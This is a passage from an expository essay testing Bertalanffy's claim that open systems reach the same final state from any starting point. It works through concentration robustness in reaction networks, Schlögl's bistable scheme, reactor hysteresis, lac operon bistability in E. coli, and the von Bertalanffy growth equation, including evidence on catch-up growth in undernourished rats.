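dA/dt = βB − αAB = B(β − αA)

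As long as some B is present, A can stop changing only when it equals β/α. If A is above that value, B forms faster than it turns back into A, so A falls toward β/α. If A is below it, B turns back faster than it forms, so A rises. *ReactionKinetics* (2011), which describes a software package for such calculations, contrasts this network with the simple reversible reaction A ⇌ B. The table makes the same comparison, with rate constants of 3 and 1 for the reversible reaction and α = β = 1 for the network.

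| Total | A ⇌ B: final A and B | A + B → 2B, B → A: final A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 and 0.375 | 0.5 and 0 |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| 8 | 2 and 6 | 1 and 7 |

With a total of 4, the two flasks end up identical. With a total of 8, both amounts double in the reversible reaction, whereas in the other network all the extra material ends up in B. If the total is below β/α, here 1, A never reaches its robust value and B disappears. If the total is above β/α and the flask starts with some B, this network is equifinal in A in exactly Bertalanffy's sense. It does not violate his second theorem, because B still depends on the total.

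Robustness is nevertheless different from equifinality. Its definition compares steady states with each other and does not require the system to reach any of them. Anderson and colleagues give the example of A + B → 2B combined with 2A + B → 3A. Here too, A has the same value in every steady state with both substances present, but any deviation from that value grows.

*Foundations of Static and Dynamic Absolute Concentration Robustness* (2021) accordingly separates static robustness, which concerns only the steady states, from dynamic robustness, which requires A to converge to the robust value. Dynamic robustness is closer to equifinality, and it can hold even when the system as a whole has no steady state. If fresh A flows steadily into the flask in the right-hand column of the table, B grows without limit while A still approaches 1. In the one-substance vessel, by contrast, a lasting increase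 in the inflow raised the final amount.

The difference comes from the way B changes. Without any inflow, dividing the rate of change of B by B gives

d(ln B)/dt = αA − β

so the logarithm of B adds up, over time, how far A has been above or below β/α. Engineers use the same arrangement, integral control, to remove lasting errors. *A hidden integral structure endows Absolute Concentration Robust systems with resilience* (2019) finds a structure of this kind in the class of networks that Shinar and Feinberg described, and connects it with their resistance to disturbance.

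### Which networks have it

Shinar and Feinberg's theorem makes it possible to recognize some robust networks without solving their equations. It assumes mass-action kinetics, in which a reaction's rate is proportional to the product of the amounts of the reacting substances. The theorem uses a number called the deficiency, which is the number of different combinations of substances at either end of the arrows, minus both the number of separate pieces in the reaction diagram and the number of independent reactions. The A–B network above has four combinations (A + B, 2B, B and A) in two pieces. It has only one independent reaction, because each reaction undoes the other's effect on the amounts. The deficiency is therefore 4 − 2 − 1 = 1.

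A substance is robust if its network has a deficiency of one, a steady state with every substance present, and two combinations that react onwards with no route back and differ only in that substance. A + B and B are two such combinations, and they differ only in A. The reversible reaction A ⇌ B has two combinations, one piece and one independent reaction, so its deficiency is zero. *A network property necessary for concentration robustness* notes that mass-conserving networks with a deficiency of zero never have a robust substance.

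Si and Tang (2026), in *Obstruction of Absolute Concentration Robustness by Conservation Laws in Non-Redundant Zero-One Networks*, give a test for when conserved totals prevent a substance from being robust. They consider networks in which no reaction uses or makes more than one molecule of any substance, and no substance appears on both sides of a reaction. This excludes A + B → 2B. They delete a substance from the network and count the independent reactions that remain. If the number is unchanged, a conservation law linked that substance to the others. If the reduced network also has an ordinary (nondegenerate) steady state, the deleted substance cannot be robust, except perhaps for specially chosen rate constants.

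Among such networks with one independent reaction, only the one in which a single substance flows in and out has robustness. That network is Bertalanffy's one-substance vessel, so within this small class he was right to associate equifinality with openness.

Networks with two independent reactions can have both a conserved total and a robust substance. One of Si and Tang's examples, a model of carbon-nanotube ropes, consists of the reversible reactions C₁ + X ⇌ C₂ and C₁ ⇌ C₂ + X. The total of C₁ and C₂ never changes. If all four rate constants are 1, C₁ and C₂ each end at half the total, and X ends at 1 whatever the total is. Mass cannot balance in both reactions unless some unlisted material enters and leaves, so this network is open.

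### The energy behind one-way reactions

The network A + B → 2B, B → A looks closed, since A and B only turn into each other. But the steady-state amount of A does not depend on the total, which is impossible in a closed mixture with detailed balance. It is possible here because each reaction runs in only one direction. In the steady state with 1 gram of A and 3 grams of B, the first reaction turns 3 grams of A into B every hour, and the second turns 3 grams of B back into A. This circulation never stops, so the steady state is not an equilibrium.

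In a real flask, both reactions would also run backwards. Let α′ and β′ be the rate constants of the reverse reactions. At equilibrium, the first reaction balances its reverse when αAB = α′B², which gives B/A = α/α′. The second balances its reverse when βB = β′A, which gives B/A = β′/β. Both reactions connect the same two substances, so at equilibrium they must agree on the ratio:

αβ = α′β′

*ReactionKinetics* derives a condition of the same form for a network named after the chemist Wegscheider. If α and β are both 1 and α′ is 1/3, then β′ must be 3. The flask then ends with three times as much B as A whatever the total, like the reversible flask, so the robustness is lost. The condition rules out making both reactions one-way, because α′ and β′ would both have to be close to zero. An undriven flask that kept circulating material in this way could in principle run a motor forever.

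Cells drive one-way reactions with ATP, the molecule that supplies energy for much of their chemistry. Shinar and Feinberg applied their theorem to a system that helps the bacterium *Escherichia coli* respond to the concentration of dissolved substances outside it. In this system, a protein called EnvZ uses ATP to attach phosphate to a second protein, OmpR, which then controls the genes for pores in the cell's outer membrane. According to Anderson and colleagues, experiments have found that the amount of OmpR carrying phosphate changes little with the total amounts of the two proteins but does change with the supply of ATP and of ADP, the molecule left after ATP is used.

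The model of this system conserves both proteins. It also treats the amounts of ATP, ADP and phosphate as constant and absorbs them into the rate constants. A system closed to matter could not keep these amounts constant if it ran only on its own ATP, so the model implicitly relies on a supply from the rest of the cell. However, light can drive reactions in a sealed flask, and in principle it could keep such a circulation going. The network needs a continuing supply of usable energy, but this need not come from an exchange of matter.

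Even with that supply, the robustness may not last. The equations treat amounts as continuous, but a cell may contain only a few molecules of a protein. Anderson and colleagues point out that in the A–B network, all the remaining B molecules will eventually turn into A by chance. Neither reaction can then run, because both need B, so every molecule remains A. They prove that a similar extinction is certain in a large class of mass-conserving networks with a deficiency of one.

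Bertalanffy defined equifinality by the state at infinite time, when the amount of A in this small system depends on the initial amount of material. With many molecules, the system can take far longer to reach that state than any period that matters to the cell. Until then, in the two examples Anderson and colleagues examined, the number of molecules of the robust substance fluctuates around the value that the continuous equations predict.

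## Open systems with more than one final state

As Bertalanffy acknowledged, some open systems never reach a steady state. Their starting state may then have a permanent effect. If two cultures of bacteria both double every hour and one begins with twice as many cells, it will always have twice as many. Volterra's equations for predators and prey, which Bertalanffy counted among the special cases of his own equations, produce endless cycles in their simplest form, and the size of the cycles depends on the starting number of animals.

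None of this contradicts Bertalanffy, because he claimed equifinality only for open systems that reach a steady state. A more serious problem for his claim is an open system that always reaches a steady state, but not always the same one.

### Two outcomes from the same inflow

The standard example is a reaction scheme proposed by the physicist Friedrich Schlögl. A vessel contains a substance X together with A and B, and an outside supply keeps the amounts of A and B constant. There are two reversible reactions:

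A + 2X ⇌ 3X

B ⇌ X

In the first, two molecules of X help to turn A into a third, so X speeds up its own production. Let x be the amount of X, and choose the constants so that the first reaction makes X at the rate 6x² and removes it at the rate x³, while the second makes it at the rate 6 and removes it at the rate 11x. Then

dx/dt = 6x² − x³ + 6 − 11x = −(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

The amount stops changing at 1, 2 or 3. At 1.9 the rate is −0.099, so x falls towards 1. At 2.1 it is +0.099, so x rises towards 3. For these two starting amounts, the exact solution is

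x(t) = 2 ± 1/√(1 + 99e^(−2t))

with the minus sign for the lower start. With time in hours, it gives:

| Hours | From 1.9 | From 2.1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 2.26 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 2.60 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 2.90 | 1.79 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

In Bertalanffy's one-substance vessel, two runs that started 50 grams apart ended with the same amount. Here, a starting gap of 0.2 grows tenfold, although the supply is the same in both cases.

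Bertalanffy's own test for stability explains why. A small deviation from a steady state changes roughly as e^(λt), where λ is −2 at x = 1, +1 at x = 2 and −2 at x = 3. Deviations from the middle state therefore grow until x reaches one of the outer two. Van Oudenaarden's lecture notes *Systems Biology* (2004) describe the same arrangement of an unstable point between two stable ones.

The system is still equifinal over a limited range. Every starting value below 2 leads to 1, including zero, when the vessel contains no X, and every starting value above 2 leads to 3. Bertalanffy's theorem also holds, because he proved it only for linear equations and this system's equation contains x² and x³. But his broader claim, that open systems which attain a steady state must show equifinality, is false.

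The supply of A and B is also what makes a second outcome possible. Left to itself, the first reaction would stop at x = 6 and the second at x = 6/11, or about 0.55. Because they disagree, material keeps passing from A to B by way of X. If someone adjusted the supply until both reactions would stop at the same amount, x*, the equation would become

dx/dt = (x² + 11)(x* − x)

which is zero only at x*. This agrees with the earlier result that a closed ideal mixture with detailed balance has a single equilibrium for given totals. In this example, then, driving the system from outside removes equifinality.

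### Ignition and extinction

Continuously fed chemical reactors can also have more than one final state. Cool fluid flows into a stirred tank, a reaction inside releases heat, and the warmed fluid flows out. Heat speeds up the reaction, which releases more heat, while the incoming fluid cools the tank.

Suppose that the reaction rate doubles with every 10 °C, that half the material reacts before leaving when the tank is at 100 °C, and that complete reaction would warm the fluid by 100 °C. If no heat escapes through the walls, the fraction that reacts at temperature T is

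f = 1/(1 + 2^((100 − T)/10))

and in a steady state T equals the feed temperature plus 100f. With the feed at 50 °C, three temperatures satisfy this condition. The tank can stay at about 54 °C, with 4 per cent of the material reacting, or at about 146 °C, with 96 per cent reacting. It can also balance at 100 °C, but a slight warming there makes the reaction release more heat than the flow carries away, and a slight cooling does the reverse.

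Suppose an operator starts with the tank cold and slowly warms the feed. The tank warms gradually until the feed reaches about 60 °C. Beyond that point the cold state no longer exists, and the tank's temperature jumps from about 78 °C to 158 °C, which is called ignition. If the operator then cools the feed back to 50 °C, the tank stays hot. The reaction goes out only when the feed drops below about 40 °C.

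This dependence on history is called hysteresis. Between 40 °C and 60 °C, the feed temperature alone does not determine whether the tank is hot or cold. A temporary change can therefore have a permanent effect, whereas the one-substance vessel returned to 20 grams once its inflow went back to normal.

Bertalanffy had set aside systems that depend on their past, and thought that describing them would require equations with terms for earlier states as well as the present one. Some systems need such terms, but the reactor does not, because its present temperature and composition determine what it does next. Its past matters only through its effect on that temperature and composition. As *Is Transcriptional Regulation of Metabolic Pathways an Optimal Strategy for Fitness?* points out, two stable states are enough to produce hysteresis, because the initial state generally determines which of them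 a system reaches.

### Bacteria with a history

The best-studied biological case is the way *Escherichia coli* switches on its genes for using lactose. A protein called the repressor normally sits on the DNA and blocks these genes. Small molecules called inducers bind to the repressor and make it release the DNA. One of the genes codes for a permease, a protein that carries inducer into the cell. A cell with many permease molecules therefore takes in more inducer, which keeps the genes on, while a cell with few takes in little, and its genes stay off.

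Novick and Weiner (1957), in *Enzyme Induction as an All-or-None Phenomenon*, demonstrated the consequences using TMG, an inducer that resembles lactose but that the cell cannot digest. Vilar, Guet and Leibler, in *Modeling network dynamics*, report that individual cells in these experiments were either on or off, so an intermediate amount of enzyme in a culture meant a mixture of the two kinds. They also report that at a certain "maintenance" concentration of TMG, cells that were already on stayed on, as did their descendants for many generations, while cells that were off stayed off, even though the two groups had the same genes and lived in the same medium.

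Ozbudak, Thattai and colleagues (2004), in *Multistability in the lactose utilization network of Escherichia coli*, measured the range of TMG concentrations over which a cell's history matters. They gave the bacteria a gene for a green fluorescent protein under the same control as the lactose genes, so that cells glowed when these genes were on. They grew one culture overnight in 1,000 micromolar TMG, which switched the genes on, and another without TMG. Then they moved samples of both into media with various TMG concentrations, let them grow for 20 hours and measured the fluorescence of about 1,000 cells from each population. They kept the populations sparse enough that the cells could not use up the TMG.

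Below 3 micromolar the cells ended up off, and above 30 micromolar they ended up on, whatever their history. Between these concentrations, their final state depended on which culture they came from. Ozbudak and colleagues drew the boundaries where fewer than 5 per cent of the cells remained in their initial state, so the boundaries are not perfectly sharp. At 18 micromolar, a population that had started off contained both kinds of cell, and the on cells glowed more than a hundred times as brightly as the off cells. The population average would have hidden this split, because it would have risen smoothly with the concentration even though hardly any cell was at the average.

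In a second part of the experiment, the team weakened the repression of the lactose genes. In normal cells, these genes are about 170 times as active without any working repressor as they are when all of it works. The team added small rings of DNA with extra binding sites, which bound some of the repressor. With about 4 rings per cell, the factor fell to 50, but the cells still switched abruptly and their state still depended on their history. With about 25 rings, it fell to 5, and the brightness of individual cells rose smoothly with TMG. The team's model had predicted this kind of change below a factor of 9, where each TMG concentration has only one steady state.

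All these bacteria were open systems that fed and excreted in the same way, but they differed in how strongly the repressor held the genes off. The permease also matters. In the model in *Relatively slow stochastic gene-state switching in the presence of positive feedback*, cells that cannot bring the inducer in have only one steady state, because the positive feedback loop is broken.

These experiments used TMG, which limits what we can conclude from them about bacteria in nature. According to *Bistability of the lac operon during growth of Escherichia coli on lactose* (2007), early studies found two stable states during growth on lactose with glucose, but not on lactose alone. Later studies with fluorescent cells found them in neither case. Both sets of studies found two stable states when the cells grew on succinate with TMG present. The experiments therefore show that a living cell can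 have two final states under the same conditions, but not that *E. coli* often does when it grows on lactose, its natural sugar.

Chance also weakens the distinction between the two states. In *Transcriptional Infidelity Promotes Heritable Phenotypic Change in a Bistable Gene Network*, Gordon, Halliday and colleagues (2009) kept switched-off cells at 6 micromolar TMG for 42 hours, and 0.3 per cent of them switched on. A cell has only about five to ten copies of the repressor, so a brief shortage can let it make enough permease to start the loop. If cells can switch in both directions, the proportion that are on should eventually stop depending on how the culture began. Such a culture could count as equifinal under Bertalanffy's definition, which is based on the state after unlimited time, but that would be little help in predicting what the culture does over the next few days.

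Multicellular organisms depend on lasting differences between their cells. Nerve and muscle cells, for example, carry essentially the same genes but must remain different. Gordon and colleagues credit the biologist Max Delbrück with the idea that cells can differ in a heritable way by settling into different steady states, each with its own set of active genes. A halved sea-urchin embryo can still become a normal larva, but it could not if all its cells converged on a single state.

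### When there is only one steady state

Openness does not guarantee a single outcome. In the 1970s, Martin Feinberg, Fritz Horn and Roy Jackson developed the deficiency zero theorem, which gives one set of conditions that do. It uses the deficiency, introduced earlier for robust networks, which is the number of combinations of substances minus the number of separate pieces of the diagram minus the number of independent reactions.

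The theorem requires mass-action kinetics, a deficiency of zero, and a path of reactions leading from the products of each reaction back to its reactants. For each set of conserved totals, such a network has exactly one steady state in which all its substances are present, whatever the positive rate constants. This steady state is stable, so the system returns to it after a small disturbance that doesn't change the totals. The theorem doesn't establish that the system converges to it from distant starting points, but mathematicians have proved this for some classes of network.

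Take a vessel in which A and B each flow in and out and also join reversibly to form C. Writing 0 for the surroundings, the diagram is

A ⇌ 0 ⇌ B

A + B ⇌ C

The network has five combinations (A, 0, B, A + B and C) in two pieces. Its three independent reactions are the exchange of A, the exchange of B and the formation of C. The deficiency is therefore 5 − 2 − 3 = 0, and every reaction has a way back. Nothing is conserved, because A and B can both leave, so there is only one steady state. If A and B each flow in at 2 units an hour and every rate constant is 1, the vessel ends with 2 units of A, 2 of B and 4 of C.

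The rate at which C forms depends on A multiplied by B, so Bertalanffy's proof for linear systems does not cover this vessel. The theorem gives a general reason why some nonlinear open systems have only one steady state, which is part of what he lacked. It also applies to closed networks such as A ⇌ B.

With A and B held constant, Schlögl's scheme reduces to 2X ⇌ 3X and 0 ⇌ X. It has four combinations in two pieces. Only one reaction is independent, because both change only the amount of X. The deficiency is therefore 1, so the theorem does not apply. The network can still have only one steady state, as it does when the supply is adjusted so that both reactions would reach equilibrium at the same amount of X.

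### Openness and the number of final states

The two distinctions, open or closed and one final state or several, can be combined in every way. In this table, the parameters and any conserved totals are the same for every start:

| | One stable final state | Several stable final states |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | One substance with a steady inflow, used up in proportion to its amount | Schlögl's reaction with constant supplies of A and B |
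| **Closed** | The reversible reaction A ⇌ B in a sealed flask | A ball in a bowl with two hollows |

Equifinality is therefore not a reliable sign of an open system, and a biologist who knows that matter flows through a system cannot infer that different starting states will lead to the same final state. Testing whether added material changes the final state does not establish whether a system is open either, because open systems can also have conserved totals.

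A well-mixed ideal solution with detailed balance at equilibrium, with all the substances present and the same totals, can have more than one stable state only if something keeps it away from equilibrium, such as a flow of matter or light shining into a sealed flask. Observing several stable states would therefore be more informative than observing only one.

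## Growth to a fixed size as the worked case

Bertalanffy's most detailed biological example of equifinality is an animal growing to its adult size. He had an equation for this growth, measurements to compare it with, and ways to check its constants independently of the fit. The equation has a single stable final size. Whether animals reach that size from different starting points depends on whether the equation's constants stay the same throughout their lives.

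August Pütter, a German physiologist, first published the equation in 1920 for aquatic animals. In *August Pütter (1879–1929) and the mechanistic origins of the temperature–size rule*, Müller and Koster (2024) conclude that Bertalanffy took most of his model from Pütter. Pütter thought that animals stop growing, even with material to spare, "because the processes of buildup and breakdown reach an equilibrium". Strictly, this is a steady state, since both processes continue.

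### The growth equation

Suppose an animal gains tissue in proportion to a surface through which it takes in food or oxygen, such as its gut or gills, and loses tissue in proportion to its whole mass. If it keeps the same shape as it grows, its surface is proportional to W^(2/3), where W is its weight. Its weight then changes at the rate

dW/dt = ηW^(2/3) − κW

where η is the constant for building up (anabolism) and κ the constant for breaking down (catabolism). Doubling an animal's length multiplies its surface by four and its mass by eight, so loss catches up with gain. With η = 10 and κ = 1, in arbitrary units:

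| Weight | Gain | Loss | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | +9 |
| 125 | 250 | 125 | +125 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1,728 | 1,440 | 1,728 | −288 |

Growth stops at a weight of (η/κ)³, here 1,000, which does not depend on the initial weight. Lighter animals grow towards it and heavier ones shrink towards it.

Because the equation contains W^(2/3), it is not linear, and Bertalanffy's theorem about linear systems does not apply to it directly. It becomes linear if we use length instead of weight. In units where W = L³, dW/dt equals 3L² dL/dt, and dividing both sides by 3L² gives

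dL/dt = η/3 − (κ/3)L

This is the equation of the one-substance vessel, with length in place of the amount of substance. Its solution is

L(t) = L* − (L* − L(0))e^(−kt)

where the final length L* is η/κ and k is κ/3. Length increases fastest at the start, whereas weight gain speeds up until the animal has reached 8/27 of its final weight, about 30 per cent, and then slows down. In von Bertalanffy (1957), in *Quantitative Laws in Metabolism and Growth*, the growth of the guppy, a small aquarium fish, shows both patterns.

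### The sturgeon's final length

Bertalanffy's 1968 book contains a table of lengths for the sturgeon *Acipenser stellatus* at every age from 1 to 22 years. His equation for it, in centimetres, is

l = 201.1 − 180e^(−0.06t)

where t is the number of years since the first measurement, at age 1.

| Age in years | Observed length | Length from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.1 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 60.1 | 59.5 |
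| 10 | 95.3 | 96.2 |
| 16 | 126.5 | 127.9 |
| 20 | 145.0 | 143.5 |
| 22 | 152.0 | 150.0 |

The equation is within 2 centimetres of the observed length at every age. But the final length of 201.1 centimetres is an extrapolation, 49 centimetres beyond the length at the oldest age measured. According to the equation, a sturgeon would reach 95 per cent of that final length at about age 49. The recorded fish were still growing by 3.4 centimetres a year at the end of the record, and their growth did not slow between the ages of 16 and 20.

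A different final length fits the data about as well. If we replace 201.1 with 215 and 0.06 with 0.0535, and keep the same length at age 1, the equation still comes within 2 centimetres of every measurement. The table is therefore good evidence that growth slows with size, but weak evidence for any particular final length. We cannot use it to test equifinality either, because it contains only one starting length.

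Bertalanffy pointed out that an equation with three or more free constants can fit almost any curve, so a good fit is weak evidence for the equation. He said that growth equations counted as a theory only if they predicted facts not yet observed and independent experiments could confirm their constants.

### Protein turnover as a check

The constant κ should be the rate at which the body breaks down and replaces its own material. In 1938 von Bertalanffy calculated from the human growth curve that people replace 1.165 grams of protein per kilogram of body weight a day. He reports that in 1949 Sprinson and Rittenberg measured 1.3 grams using a heavy isotope of nitrogen. For the rat, the growth curve gave 0.045 of the total a day, and isotope measurements gave about 0.04.

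When he made these calculations, physiologists believed turnover was much slower, at 0.4 to 0.6 grams per kilogram a day in people and less than 0.003 of the total a day in rats. He therefore could not have adjusted his constants to match the accepted figures, which makes the later agreement more impressive.

Human growth, however, follows his curve only from puberty, because childhood is far longer than the equation allows. The equation also needs one set of constants for rats below about 100 grams and another for heavier rats. The figure of 0.045 belongs to the second set.

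A change of constants during normal growth need not prevent equifinality. If the change happens at a certain weight, every rat that grows past that weight ends up with the same second set of constants, however long it took to get there. McCance (1976) gives some support for this in *Critical periods of growth*, arguing that sexual maturity depends on the body's mass and composition rather than its age.

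### Animals with no final size in the equation

Bertalanffy reasoned that building tissue takes energy from respiration, so how an animal's oxygen consumption rises with its weight should determine the exponent in the first term of his equation. He therefore did not assume that every animal gains tissue in proportion to a surface. He could then predict the shape of a species' growth curve from measurements of its oxygen consumption.

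In the woodlouse *Armadillidium*, for example, the output of carbon dioxide per gram falls by about half as the animal grows from 15 to 160 milligrams, but the output per unit of surface hardly changes. This fits the exponent 2/3. In a stick insect, oxygen consumption per gram stays almost constant from 8 to 850 milligrams. The exponent is then 1, and the growth equation becomes

dW/dt = (η − κ)W

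If η is larger than κ, the insect grows exponentially and never reaches a steady state. Like the two bacterial cultures that double every hour, two larvae with the same constants but different starting weights never converge.

Von Bertalanffy found this second type of growth in insect larvae and some land snails. Metamorphosis, which the growth equation does not describe, ends growth in the larvae, and the seasons interrupt it in the land snails. Pond snails belong to a third type, with an exponent between 2/3 and 1, and do approach a final size.

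For any exponent m below 1, the final weight is

W* = (η/κ)^(1/(1−m))

and at m = 1 no such formula exists. A larva and a fish are equally open systems, so exchanging matter cannot be what gives the fish a fixed size. The fish has one because its losses rise more steeply with weight than its gains.

### Rats whose growth stopped

As evidence of equifinality in a living animal, Bertalanffy cited an experiment in which a vitamin deficiency stopped the growth of young rats at 50 days old. After returning to a normal diet, they reached the same final weight as rats whose growth had never stopped. In the equation, the deficiency is a temporary change in the constants, so it doesn't change the final weight, just as a brief change of inflow had no lasting effect in the one-substance vessel.

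The equation also implies that a delayed rat should grow like a younger rat of the same size, because growth depends only on present size. Suppose two rats are growing towards a length of 20 centimetres, with k = 0.02 per day. One stops at 10 centimetres for 40 days, while the other keeps growing and reaches 15.5. When the first starts growing again, it gains 0.2 centimetres a day and the other gains only 0.09. The shorter rat catches up without any mechanism in its body that compares its length with a target.

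McCance describes children's recovery from a food shortage similarly. A child who gets plenty of good food again eats roughly the amount expected for its size, not its age, and gains weight faster than other children of that age, which is called catch-up growth. The review *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* sets four conditions for catch-up growth in height: something must inhibit growth, the child must grow more slowly as a result, the inhibiting condition must ease, and the child must then grow faster than normal. The growth equation meets the last condition if "normal" means normal for the child's age.

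But Bertalanffy had used equifinality to choose the equation, so the rats' recovery is not a surprising prediction of the theory. He argued that growth rate could not depend directly on age, since animals can reach the same final weight at different times, so he left age out. An equation without age in it will predict full recovery whenever the constants return to normal. Checking whether some animals fail to recover is a harder test.

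### Rats that stay small

McCance and his colleague Widdowson found such animals. In the experiment McCance describes, two litters of rats born on the same day were mixed, and one mother nursed three of the pups while the other nursed about eighteen. At weaning, the pups from the group of three were two to three times as large as the others. All the rats then had unlimited good food, but the smaller rats showed no sign of catching up.

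If both groups had the same constants, this could not happen under the equation. With κ at 0.045 a day, the gap in length should halve about every 46 days, so only a tenth of it would remain after five months.

The outcome depends on when the rats go hungry and for how long:

| Period of undernutrition | Recovery with full feeding |
|---|---|
| Suckling, in a large litter | None |
| Weeks 3 to 12, or longer | Incomplete, at least in males |
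| Weeks 9 to 12 | Complete |

Underfeeding suckling rats almost inevitably changes how the mother cares for her pups, as *Effects of early-life undernutrition in artificially reared rats* points out. This is a particular problem for studies of behaviour, but it could also affect growth. Pigs and guinea pigs offer a partial check because some are much smaller than their littermates at birth, before nursing could affect their size. In pigs, this can happen because the embryo implanted where the blood supply was poor. According to McCance, these animals do not catch up either.

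The evidence on later undernutrition is less clear. In *Variation in Protein and Calorie Consumption Following Protein Malnutrition in Rattus norvegicus*, Jones and German (2013) ended protein malnutrition in rats after 40, 60 or 90 days. The rats eventually equalled or exceeded normal rats in weight and bone length, even though they chose to eat fewer calories after the change of diet. This looks like a much fuller recovery than McCance reported after long undernutrition. A shortage of protein may do less lasting harm than a general shortage of food. However, rats that end up larger than the controls are not strictly equifinal with them.

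The evidence from children is harder to interpret, because experimenters cannot control their diets in this way. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* finds that adoption and foster care, which improve living conditions far more than most nutrition programmes do, lead to only partial recovery in height. McCance also discusses the Bundi, an upland people of New Guinea, whose men kept growing until about age 24 but remained shorter than British men. This comparison cannot show a failure to catch up, because the Bundi's diet had not improved, and it cannot rule out a genetic difference.

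### How early hunger could change the final size

McCance suggested that early hunger changes appetite. In his view, the parts of the hypothalamus that control eating develop during a critical period and adjust to the animal's size at that time. He thought this period fell around the fifth day after birth in rats, and before birth in pigs and guinea pigs. Animals that are small during the critical period later eat enough for a small body and do not feel unusually hungry. He noted that they showed none of the usual signs of undernourishment and behaved as if they were genetically small.

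Later work on appetite gives this idea some support. *Development of the Hypothalamic Melanocortin System* reviews studies of a group of nerve cells that help suppress appetite. In the pups of mothers on a low-protein diet, these cells form abnormal connections. Early catch-up growth reduces the abnormality, while late catch-up growth leaves permanent defects. This shows that early feeding can permanently alter the brain's control of eating, but it does not establish McCance's proposal that early feeding sets appetite to match body size.

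*Is Early Puberty Triggered by Catch-Up Growth Following Undernutrition?* describes a different explanation, from Winick and Noble. A young rat grows by adding cells until about weaning, and after that mostly by enlarging the cells it has. Undernutrition before weaning leaves it with too few cells, whereas later undernutrition only makes the cells smaller, which food can reverse. This explains the small pups from the large litter and the full recovery after weeks 9 to 12. It does not explain why rats underfed from week 3 to week 12 recovered only partly, since they had finished adding cells before the underfeeding began.

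McCance suspected that age was the cause in those rats. He argued that cell division slows from conception onwards and stops at an age characteristic of the species, so an animal whose growth is held back for long enough reaches that age before it has finished growing. If McCance was right, Bertalanffy's equation should have included age.

Appetite and cell number could both affect growth through the constants. If early hunger lowers η by 20 per cent and leaves κ unchanged, the final length, η/κ, also falls by 20 per cent, and the final weight is almost halved, because 0.8³ is 0.51. The rat still recovers from a later illness, but it returns to the lower weight. Its growth is equifinal for a given η, but η depends on what happened in the first days of its life.

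After the critical period, η is like the conserved total in a closed flask. Growth therefore counts as equifinal if we treat η as a fixed parameter, but not if we treat it as part of the animal's state at birth.

Bertalanffy expected regulation to have limits. He thought an organism begins as a system of interacting parts and gradually turns into fixed mechanisms, which regulate less well. On this view, younger animals should recover better than older ones, but among McCance's rats the older ones recovered better. One could reply that the critical period is when the fixed mechanism forms, so that a disturbance at that time becomes part of it.

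### The dispute over the physiology

Von Bertalanffy admitted that he never had a satisfactory explanation for the exponent 2/3. The usual explanation for why metabolism follows surface area was that warm-blooded animals lose heat through their skin, but he showed that the rule also holds for fish and some invertebrates, which do not regulate their temperature. He had hoped to find that cells respire more slowly in larger animals. When he compared isolated tissues from rats of different sizes, respiration fell clearly with body size in the diaphragm, slightly in muscle, liver and heart, and not at all in brain, lung or kidney.

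The biologist Hemmingsen objected that Bertalanffy had too few examples, and Bertalanffy entirely agreed. Another biologist, Berg, objected that the constants were not constant, because he had found that the relation between size and oxygen consumption in snails varies with the season. Bertalanffy replied that the growth of snails has seasonal breaks too, and that his theory concerned the relation between metabolism and growth, not fixed values for each species. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it weakens the case for a fixed final size, because anything that changes the constants also changes the size at which growth stops.

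Later models use an equation of much the same form but give different explanations for it. Kearney and Kooijman's *A comment on the growth model of Sibly and Brown* compares several of them. West, Brown and Enquist proposed in 2001 that the exponent for gain is 3/4, arguing from the branching networks that carry resources through the body. Kooijman's model adds a reserve, which smooths out the supply of food to the rest of the body. When food and shape are constant, the rest of the body grows according to an equation like Pütter's, with the same exponents. But growth in this model is the difference between the food an animal assimilates and what it uses for maintenance, not between building up and breaking down.

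If different accounts of the body can produce the same growth curve, a good fit does not show which account is correct. *Should We Care If Models Are Phenomenological or Mechanistic?* (2019) reports that another model fits the growth of fish as well as the models of Pütter, Bertalanffy and West do. It argues that the existing models, including Kooijman's, should be revised because they fail to predict that reproductive output rises more than proportionally with body size.

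The disagreement continues. Kearney (2021), in *What is the status of metabolic theory*, describes growth models as a topic of "great confusion and controversy" and calls for a coordinated programme of experiments to test them. *The untapped power of a general theory of organismal metabolism* (2024) presents Kooijman's Dynamic Energy Budget theory as a unified account of how mass, energy and entropy flow through an organism. Müller and Koster accept that Pütter's exponents may need revision, but defend his attempt to explain growth by a mechanism.

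For equifinality, the exact exponents matter less than their order. If gain is proportional to W^m and loss to W^n, with m smaller than n, the final weight is

W* = (η/κ)^(1/(n−m))

which does not contain the initial weight. The exponents do affect how strongly the final weight responds to a change in the constants. With Bertalanffy's 2/3 and 1, a 1 per cent rise in η/κ makes the adult about 3 per cent heavier. In 2020 Sibly and Brown proposed 2/3 for gain and 3/4 for loss. Kearney and Kooijman reject the reasoning behind their model, partly because it implies that capillaries have no mass, but its equation still has a final weight. With those exponents, the same 1 per cent rise makes the adult almost 13 per cent heavier, so even a slight lasting effect of early hunger on η would matter a great deal.

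## Regulation by flow and regulation by feedback

In Bertalanffy's growth equation, a rat whose growth has been delayed can catch up without measuring how far behind it is. A thermostat, by contrast, measures a room's temperature and turns on the heating when the reading drops below a set value. Bertalanffy thought that organisms regulate themselves in both ways. He called regulation through the interplay of processes in an open system primary, and regulation through fixed structures, such as a thermostat, secondary.

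His examples of primary regulation included the reaction networks of respiration and photosynthesis, and the recovery of divided embryos. Secondary regulation includes the control of blood sugar, in which receptors respond to the sugar level and hormones change how much sugar the liver stores or releases.

Bertalanffy held that primary regulation comes first, both in evolution and in the life of each organism. The body keeps breaking down and replacing the cells and molecules that carry out secondary regulation, so some more basic process has to maintain them. He thought an organism becomes "mechanized" as it develops. Conscious actions, for example, become automatic with practice. Mechanization makes the organism more efficient, but he expected it also to make regulation poorer with age.

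He also put the division to practical use, warning that physiologists who treat all regulation as feedback will "look for mechanisms where there are none" (quoted in Drack and Pouvreau).

### Bertalanffy's criteria for feedback

Bertalanffy gave three criteria for a feedback system:

- Its regulation depends on an arrangement that already exists, which he called a "structure" in a broad sense.
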